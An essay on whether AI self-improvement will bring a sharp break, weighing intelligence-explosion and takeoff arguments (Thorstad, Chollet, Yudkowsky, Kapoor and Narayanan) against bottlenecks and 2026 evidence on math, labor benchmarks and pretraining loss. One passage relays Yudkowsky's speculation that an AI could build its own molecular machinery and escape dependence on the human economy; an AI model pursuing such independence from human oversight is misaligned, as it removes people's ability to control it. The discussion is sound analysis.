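Chollet and his critics were partly measuring different things. Output can grow exponentially while each researcher contributes less and less to it, as long as the number of researchers also grows quickly. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives computer chips as an example. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. The industry kept up the pace only by using vastly more money and labour. Productivity fell even further in drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

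Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He argues that the difficulty comes from the pond, whoever is fishing, so AI researchers would face it too. Intel's loop was real, but with each cycle the next improvement became harder to find, and Intel's better tools did not fully make up for that.

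Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of the claim's defenders is David Chalmers, who also co-wrote the paper on Otto's notebook. Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person would have designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest improvements had not yet been made. Growth that is fast at first often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

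The growth that a feedback loop produces depends heavily on how long each cycle takes. Suppose that each generation of AI is twice as able as the one before. If every generation takes a year, ability grows exponentially. If each takes half as long as the last, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on. These times never add up to more than 24 months, so ability grows without limit as the two-year mark approaches. If they instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, which is 12 divided by the number of the generation, the total time has no upper limit. Ability then stays finite at any given date, but it still grows faster than any exponential.

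*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this "generation time" as a factor that earlier models neglected. It finds that vertical growth is harder to achieve than those models suggest, because the generation time has to approach zero rapidly, which is difficult when training a large model takes weeks or months. But it also finds an important class of growth between exponential and vertical.

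The record of past loops is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts but weaker evidence against forecasts of merely rapid growth. In a model that Thorstad takes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An ability that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad thinks exponential growth like this is often too slow to count as an explosion, but most people who lived through those twenty years would probably call them a sharp break.

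Yudkowsky also warns against reasoning that something must be harmless because it has a precedent. Hydrogen bombs and supernovae lie on a continuum, since both release energy by fusing light elements, but governments' success in managing the bombs doesn't mean anyone could manage a supernova. Likewise, a chain reaction in uranium and a growing investment fund are both feedback loops, but the chain reaction runs far faster than any person can react. We therefore can't tell how fast AI research will go just from knowing that it is a feedback loop like Intel's.

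### Whether AI is another such tool

In *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan classed search engines as "intelligence augmentation", the use of computing and data to add to human intelligence and creativity. A search engine augments its user's memory and factual knowledge, and a translation program augments the ability to communicate. Jordan thought most of the field's valuable work was of this kind, and that the dream of a machine that imitates a person had distracted people from it. An assistant that finds, summarises and translates information easily fits this description.

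In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extended the series further back in time. They argue that a language model gives people a new way to use what others have written, as print, libraries and internet search did before it, and that people misunderstand these models when they treat them as intelligent agents in the making. They also compare language models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense information that no one person could handle into something usable, such as a price. These earlier technologies changed societies profoundly, and people had to build new institutions, such as newspapers with editors, to cope with them. On this account, an assistant belongs in the same family as a search engine because both depend on what people have already found out.

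Kapoor and Narayanan see continuity in the technology as well, and treat the generality of language models as a further step in a process that began with the first programmable computers. They describe a "ladder of generality" on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Early computers did one job each, programmable ones could do any job that someone wrote a program for, and today's language models take instructions in plain English.

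All these accounts face the difficulty that earlier tools left people as the one part nobody could replace. Intel's computers became faster with every generation of chips, but its engineers did not. If one part of a loop stays at the same speed while the others get faster, it eventually limits the whole loop. Intel's engineers may therefore be one of the main reasons why its loop never accelerated out of control. If so, we can learn little from the precedent about a loop in which AI also does the engineers' work. Similarly, earlier tools took over only the finding in the doctor's case, whereas an agent could take over every step.

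Naam could reply that engineers were never the only limit on Intel's pace, since the company also had to build factories and find customers. That is true, but the argument would then depend on how strong the other limits are rather than on AI's resemblance to earlier tools.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to Chollet is also a problem for Farrell and colleagues. Human players developed the art of Go over many centuries through game records and the teaching of masters, and the first AlphaGo learned partly from such records. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far stronger than any person after playing against itself for three days. Chollet had argued that no single AI could outdo what civilisation achieves collectively, but AlphaGo Zero did so in Go. Yudkowsky adds that groups of people combine their abilities poorly. In one chess game, the world champion Garry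 Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 answer to this was that Go is a closed world, in which a program can generate its own games and always determine who won. They expected such learning to help in only a few other fields, perhaps including programming. How widely this answer applies depends on how many fields let a machine check its own work, and AI's results in mathematics during 2026 suggest that the exceptions are important.

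They make a similar allowance for chess, conceding that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few real tasks are like this, because few depend on high-speed calculation. But in any task that is like chess, "people who have the help of AI" would only be carrying out the program's decisions, as the man who placed AlphaGo's stones did.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case rests partly on human choice. They argue that however capable AI becomes, people can choose to keep it as a tool and not let it act without oversight. They also expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so, since failures of unsupervised systems are expensive, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary. This makes the third premise, "AI is another such tool", partly a recommendation, because it would be true if companies and governments decide to make it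 so. The printing press required no such decision because it could not set its own type.

### When thinking is no longer the bottleneck

Vinding argues that if a million times as many skilled programmers began to work on AI tomorrow, the supply of computer hardware and energy would soon limit them, and they would then face the familiar task of improving the whole economy. Chollet gives the general reason in the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that self-improvement is real, but says that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

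Thorstad illustrates this with a rule about computer programs that engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

When nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous, the whole process is only about ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. In AI research, the remaining tenth might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

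Chollet's essay claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky calls this startling, and imagines AI researchers whose minds run 1,000 times faster than normal but who have to wait for ordinary computers to run their experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up fiftyfold rather than a thousandfold. If we put his guess into the formula, thinking would have to take up about 98 percent of research time, which seems too high for a field in which researchers compete for computing power. But the formula assumes that the proportions of thinking and waiting are fixed, whereas Yudkowsky expects the accelerated researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. The two sides' most important disagreement is probably over how far clever planning can replace experiments, and general reasoning about bottlenecks won't settle it.

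Yudkowsky also points out that people get round bottlenecks. The world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. An AI that could design proteins to order might, he suggests, build its own molecular machinery and stop depending on most of what the human economy produces. This last step is speculative, since a design for a molecular machine is useless until someone or something builds and tests it. But he is right that a bottleneck delays progress only for as long as it takes to find a way round it, which depends partly on who is looking for one.

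Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the most important bottlenecks come after the research. They divide the path from a new AI method to its effects into four stages: the method itself, useful products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares this process to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. They gained much more once they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised work to suit electricity, which took decades. Institutions can be even slower to change. American air traffic control relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

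In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two authors explicitly predict that AI's effects will arrive slowly even if its abilities improve fast, because the limits are outside the machine and a better design cannot remove them. They do not predict that the abilities will stop improving. They extend their prediction even to AI that improves itself, though they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone builds such AI.

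One of the guide's examples is evidence both for and against gradual adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day, so having access to an ability evidently doesn't mean people will use it. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to one automatically when a question seemed to need it. Some barriers to adoption, like the layout of a factory, are hard to change, but a company can remove others by changing a default setting.

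### The evidence from 2026

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI can do so much of it. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that with AI, coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. The formula above gives these figures if writing code was a little over a third of the work of releasing a program and nothing else became faster. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. This calculation is rough, since 180 percent is the top of a range and more activity is not the same as more speed, but it fits the fourth premise well. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and persuading them may be getting harder as the number of programs grows.

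In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined a case where it was hard to see how much of this other work people had done. Google had announced that a team of AI agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. Google also did not report whether the agents had copied existing code, which is plentiful because students often write simple operating systems as an exercise. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still accepted the demonstration as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

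Productivity growth in the economy as a whole shows no sign of a break from its recent trend. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, a rate near the bottom of its range for the previous two years. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this, but it is also consistent with the early stages of a much faster change, because an acceleration that has so far happened in a few companies would hardly change a national average.

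AI companies are therefore a better place to look for the start of such a change. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code and documents for the first Claude models themselves until 2023. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but so large an increase in six months is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

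The speedup implied by a 26 percent share is easy to misjudge. The table uses Amdahl's law to calculate it for the extreme case in which AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed of the whole, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

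The bottleneck argument is right that when AI does 26 percent of the work, the work as a whole speeds up only modestly. But the same law implies that most of the acceleration comes at the end. Going from 1 to 26 percent raises the speed by about a third, whereas going from 90 to 99 percent raises it tenfold. Even if AI's share of the work rose quite smoothly, the pace of research would change little for a long time and then a great deal. The bottleneck argument therefore supports gradual change only while some bottleneck remains that AI cannot take over.

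Several things could plausibly slow AI's self-improvement. Anthropic's figure concerns its research and development work, and having AI lead more of that work does not shorten a training run or deliver more chips. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts losses within the part that AI does. It expects models to become central to building their successors, but with enough friction to prevent a runaway, because the more agents and computing power a company applies to a problem, the more they repeat one another's work. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's older idea of a "complexity brake", the growing difficulty of each further step towards understanding intelligence. Thorstad's comparison of research to fishing in a pond that gradually empties makes a similar point. Whether research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows is an empirical question. The history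 of computer chips is less informative here than it looks, because the chip industry had to recruit and train each additional researcher, while an AI company can copy one.

The case for gradual change is thus stronger for the economy than for AI research. Hospitals, courts and power grids will probably keep changing only as fast as their staff, rules and budgets allow. But slow change can still be profound. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent, and that it mattered because it continued for decades. By the end, most people in the industrial countries had a different kind of life, though there had been no sharp break in any single year.

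Institutions also slow down only those who have to work through them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in an essay from May 2026 that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse, since an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for any organisation to adapt. For misuse, they rely instead on strengthening society's defences. AI companies can also avoid much of the delay. A hospital must train its staff, satisfy its regulator and protect its patients' records before using a new model, while the company that made the model can immediately use it to work on the next one.

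## What would count as a break or a difference in kind

A forecast that AI will bring no sharp break could mean that change will be slow, that it will be continuous, or that it will be only a change of degree. Change is fast when a lot of it happens each year. It is discontinuous when some measure jumps far above what its earlier trend predicted. It is a change in kind, or a qualitative shift, when more of the earlier tool would not have produced what the new system does or the role it leaves people. People arguing about AI often confuse these, but each can happen without the others.

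Fast progress, a sudden jump and a difference in kind are separate things, so evidence that AI has improved smoothly does not show that it has improved slowly, or that an assistant does the same job as a search engine. Computer chips improved fast for decades, but each doubling arrived roughly on schedule and chips went on doing the same job. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but was not a new kind of vehicle. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was a new kind of vehicle, but at about 30 miles an hour it was slower than an express train.

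### Jumps measured in years

The researchers behind AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for jumps in the history of technology to help judge how likely they are in AI. They measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It also calls a jump "robust" if its researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it.

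The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen contained one equal to at least a hundred. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, among them the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are in general.

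Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in such networks, was less than ten years ahead of previous results, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison. The rating of the best chess program rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018, and the curve shows nothing unusual at the point where programs overtook the world champion. Yet the game changed enormously for chess players over that period, as programs went from losing to strong amateurs to beating every human player.

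The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. The first Atlantic cable was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message, while the total capacity of communication links (bandwidth times distance) grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.3 for measures of how well a product served its purpose. A jump on a narrow AI benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a jump in what people can do with AI.

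Whether something counts as a break also depends on the curve fitted to past data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola. Growth of 20 percent a year would therefore look like a break to an economist used to 3 percent, but like a late return to the trend to someone looking at the full 10,000 years.

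### Continuous growth can be very fast

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Nick Bostrom, as summarised by AI Impacts, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

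Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in modern economic history. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse machine is easier to build, so somebody will build it before the better one, and it will already transform the economy and warfare almost as much. On this view, continuity means that AI has a large effect on the world sooner, before anyone has built the most powerful systems.

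*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a continuous AI takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is about as high as the points a millimetre away but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. This change would be continuous, but a government that took three years to pass a law would miss nearly all of it.

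*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI could appear abruptly in economic statistics. Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent of world output and this output grows tenfold every year, while all other output grows by 3 percent. Total output would rise by about 4 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, then multiply more than fivefold in the fourth. Although AI output grows at the same rate throughout, an economist who looked only at the total would notice little until the second or third year. Bottlenecks would probably prevent growth this fast, but slower growth could also be hidden in productivity figures that show little change.

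### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics in 2026 is a good test case for the measure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By its count, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months of 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

The earlier total can therefore be at most 31 problems in 34 years, or about 0.91 a year. At that rate, 32 problems would take at least 35 years, but they took half a year. The jump is therefore more than 34 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is moderate on AI Impacts' scale. It would be large only if mathematicians had resolved ten or fewer of these problems between 1992 and 2025.

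This result comes partly from treating the six months as a single data point. If we enter each solution separately, most are worth about a year of progress and don't count as jumps, but the rate of solutions has risen at least seventyfold. Some results did arrive together, however. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on one Tuesday in October. Ninety of these were among 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

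The choice of problems matters even more. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, keeps a public list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some famous and many obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, including some that had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open. That is about 33 every six months. Thirty-two solutions in half a year would therefore have been unremarkable for Bloom's list, but solving that many of the 100 most-discussed problems would normally take more than a generation.

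The count also reflects how many problems were tried. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results, a rate of roughly 9 percent, and OpenAI counts only 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions. No department of mathematicians could try 4,000 problems at once, and a human who spent a few hours on each would probably solve none. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by checking a vast number of cases. djbinder found a similar share among AI's solutions to the top 300 problems, slightly below the share among human solutions over the past decade.

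These details affect the size of the jump more than whether there was one. For famous mathematical problems, 2026 was a clear departure from the past. It is less clear whether AI departed from its own trend, because it had solved almost no famous problems before, and a steadily improving system has to solve its first one at some point.

### The same year on other measures

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

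The index is too new to have an earlier trend, so we can't tell whether this apparent jump is a real one. If scores had climbed evenly from zero after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would have gained less than one percentage point a year, and the later rise would equal about 44 years of progress at that rate. If they had instead multiplied by 16.5 every year, as they did afterwards, the best score in October 2024 would have been 0.15 percent, too low to detect with a few hundred projects, and there would be no jump. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year is certainly fast, and that speed matters more to a freelancer than whether the rise was discontinuous.

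Pretraining loss has a longer record. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of the first stage of its training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss fell by 0.117 over the nine months to November 2026, which would have taken about 5.3 years at the old rate. The models were therefore less than five years ahead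 of the old trend, well short of even a moderate jump. If the new rate continues, they will be ten years ahead in the autumn of 2027.

The change may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the next model as the result of two years of research arriving at once. If so, the old rate was unusually low and part of the acceleration is catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small.

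Much of what users notice also does not show up in loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later, reward-based stage of training that teaches a model to write programs and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of the company's progress came from reinforcement learning.

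Progress on broader measures changed pace at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four of these measures and found that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of models that reason before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of the measures was Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of blog posts begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's progress on this index doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, so combining their results would exaggerate the acceleration.

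Loss was nearly flat when Epoch's index sped up, but in 2026 it fell steeply while the index and another broad measure stayed on trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a METR note of December 5 on this gap. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Neither loss nor the index is the true scale of ability. The units of an index like Epoch's depend on the statistical model behind it, much as IQ units do, and nobody knows how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by a tenth.

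### How steady improvement produces sudden results

Many tasks require a long chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets all *n* steps of a task right with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Almost never |
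| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each row has a tenth as many mistakes as the one above it. Suppose developers achieve this reduction every two years. Someone who gives the system tasks of 100 steps would see it fail almost every time, then succeed on more than a third of them two years later, and on nine-tenths two years after that. Someone who measures the same system by the length of task it completes half the time would see a steady tenfold rise, from about 7 steps to 69 to 693.

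Real mistakes are not independent, and a good worker notices and fixes some of them, so the formula is too pessimistic about long tasks. Learning to fix mistakes is also another way that success can come suddenly. A system that is right 99 percent of the time and learns to correct nine-tenths of its mistakes does as well as one that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

Aeroplanes similarly became faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. Ships held the record for the fastest crossing until then, and the first aeroplane to cross non-stop was several times faster than any ship. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 350 years of progress, at the previous rate, in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. People could have predicted the jump by following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following only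 the crossing record.

This is a problem for Christiano's argument that a slightly worse machine comes first and has nearly as much effect. An aeroplane that can fly nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic is only slightly worse than one that can fly the whole way, but it can't take passengers to New York. The argument works better for the whole economy, where tasks vary in length and a system that fails at the long ones can still do the short ones. In any particular job, both the effect and the change in what is left for people can be abrupt. An office whose system completes 37 percent of its tasks needs someone to check every task and redo many of them. At 99 percent, the manager may decide to check only a sample, which changes the staff's role even though the system has only become more reliable.

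### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could far exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does everything a person's mind can do, but much faster. One that ran ten thousand times as fast as a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any group that exists today. There are already hints of this. Live Science reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the equations of fluid flow for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

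People could in principle make up for a lack of speed by taking longer, and for a lack of numbers by adding colleagues. Only a difference in quality seems to put something permanently out of their reach. This suggests testing for a difference in kind by asking whether a person with a search engine could do the same task, given enough time. The doctor choosing between two blood thinners could certainly manage without her assistant if she had a free afternoon. A chimpanzee would not discover calculus even with a million years in a library. If an assistant were as far beyond us as we are beyond the chimpanzee, a person with a search engine could not do what it does, however long they had.

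The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. He starts from a result in computer science, that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. He takes the brain to be such a computer and understanding to be a kind of computation. If so, a cleverer machine could differ from a person only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools.

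This also lets Deutsch answer the comparison with chimpanzees. He accepts that people differ in kind from other animals, but thinks this is because people have crossed a threshold, and that there is no further one to cross. Numeral systems are one of his examples. Tally marks and Roman numerals soon become impractical for writing larger numbers, whereas ten digits with place value can express any whole number. An eleventh digit would make some numbers shorter, but would not let us write any new ones.

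In one version of this argument, which has circulated on internet forums in the 2020s, the "super" in superintelligence comes from the equipment. A crane lifts more than a person can, but it is still lifting. Likewise, a machine that thinks faster, remembers more and shares its knowledge between copies would still be doing what people do when they think. Defenders add that a proof no mathematician could follow, however long they studied it, would not be a superior proof, because nobody would have grounds to accept it. However, a simple program can check each step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can have excellent grounds for accepting a proof that none of them has followed.

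Deutsch's argument is also less secure than the theorem it starts from. The theorem is about carrying out computations, which a person can do without understanding them. Someone with a pencil could work through the arithmetic of a language model by hand. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each word would take some 200 billion operations, or over 60,000 years at one every ten seconds. The person could then write down the model's next word without knowing why it was the right one. The test is meaningful only if the person also understands the work, and it is a conjecture that human understanding has no limits. A defender can point out that people have often made large ideas manageable by breaking long proofs into lemmas and naming complicated things so that they can think about them as one.

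The more practical objection is that a lifetime is not long enough. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. A person reading day and night would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. A society can divide the reading among its members, but then no single person has read enough to notice a connection between two distant parts of it. Extra time also doesn't always let people match a machine. Before computers, people who played chess by post had days to think about each move, and today's programs would still beat them easily while taking only seconds per move. In medicine or war, an answer is no use if it comes after the patient has died or the city has fallen.

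This shows that the enough-time test is too lenient to settle a dispute about tools, though it doesn't refute Deutsch, whose claim is about what people could understand in principle. Given enough time, anyone who can read could do with a library card whatever they can do with a search engine, and a clerk could do a pocket calculator's work by hand. By this test, nearly every information technology differs only in degree from what came before, including those that transformed how people live. If the same is true of superhuman assistants, we learn only that they are not beyond all human understanding.

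A more useful comparison holds the person's time fixed and improves the earlier tool instead. Even if a search engine were instantaneous, covered every document ever written and always ranked the most relevant one first, the doctor would still have to combine the results herself. An assistant has therefore already taken over a step that better searching would not. The perfect search engine would also have no answer to return for a question that nobody has yet answered.

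## Finding an existing answer and producing a new one

One proposed difference in kind is that a search engine can only return what someone has already written, whereas a superhuman assistant could produce answers nobody has written. People who expect no difference in kind sometimes reply that discovery is also a kind of search, and that the assistant is searching a larger space. Both sides use "search" correctly, but in different senses.

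### Searching documents and searching possibilities

A search engine searches a collection of pages that people have already written. Another sense of "search" comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they described solving a problem as a search through a "problem space", made up of a starting state, the moves that lead from one state to another, and a test for recognising a solution. In chess, the states are positions and the moves are legal moves. In mathematics, a state might be everything proved so far, and a move might be one more step of reasoning. The searcher constructs these states along the way, so nobody needs to have stored them beforehand.

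Most problem spaces are too large to go through in order. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The number of possible strings of 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A computer that had read a billion billion of these strings every second since the Big Bang would have read fewer than 10³⁶ of them by now. The full set includes a correct short answer to almost every question that has one, including questions nobody has answered yet. But a library of all the strings would be useless, because each string would need a catalogue number of about 470 digits. That number carries as much information as the string itself, so finding the right string would be as hard as writing it.

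Something therefore has to guide the search. Simon's example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one and needs about 500. A language model also guides the search, because at each point it gives almost no probability to nearly all of its 50,000 tokens. Even if it left only three serious candidates each time, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible paragraphs. The model can write only a few of them, so either its first attempts must be good or a test must reject the bad ones.

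Search engines and assistants both search in this sense, but so does a composer, who searches the space of possible symphonies. In a large problem space, nearly all the difficulty is in guiding the search, and guiding it well is much of what people mean by skill. Adding pages to a search engine's index does not provide that guidance. The two kinds of search are still connected, because a language model learns to guide its writing from text that people wrote. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the model only recombines what it has read, and to ask how much recombination can achieve.

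### Fish oil and cold fingers

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, the small arteries of the fingers and toes close in the cold, leaving the skin white and numb. By the mid-1980s, medical papers had reported that many patients had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that constricted too readily. Papers about diet had reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less likely to constrict. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read both and proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge", because the findings were all in print but nobody had connected them.

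Swanson's case falls between retrieval and discovery. A search engine could have returned either group of papers. It would have been unlikely to show them together unless the user typed both "fish oil" and "Raynaud's", and a user who did that would already have had the idea. An assistant asked what might help Raynaud's patients could make the connection itself by looking up treatments for each of their symptoms.

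The published facts made Swanson's conclusion plausible but did not prove it. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing it, in which case thinning the blood would not help. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with the primary form of the condition, which is not caused by another disease, but not for those with the secondary form. Swanson was therefore partly right, but reading the existing literature could not have shown which patients fish oil would help.

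Enough links of this sort would amount to a good deal of science. Ten thousand specialised topics form about 50 million pairs, more than any group of people could examine, but a large team of AI agents could at least take a first look at them all. Mathematicians also value such links. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require somebody to create a new type of mathematics or discover a connection between two areas that had been separate. On this view, finding a link could be enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics.

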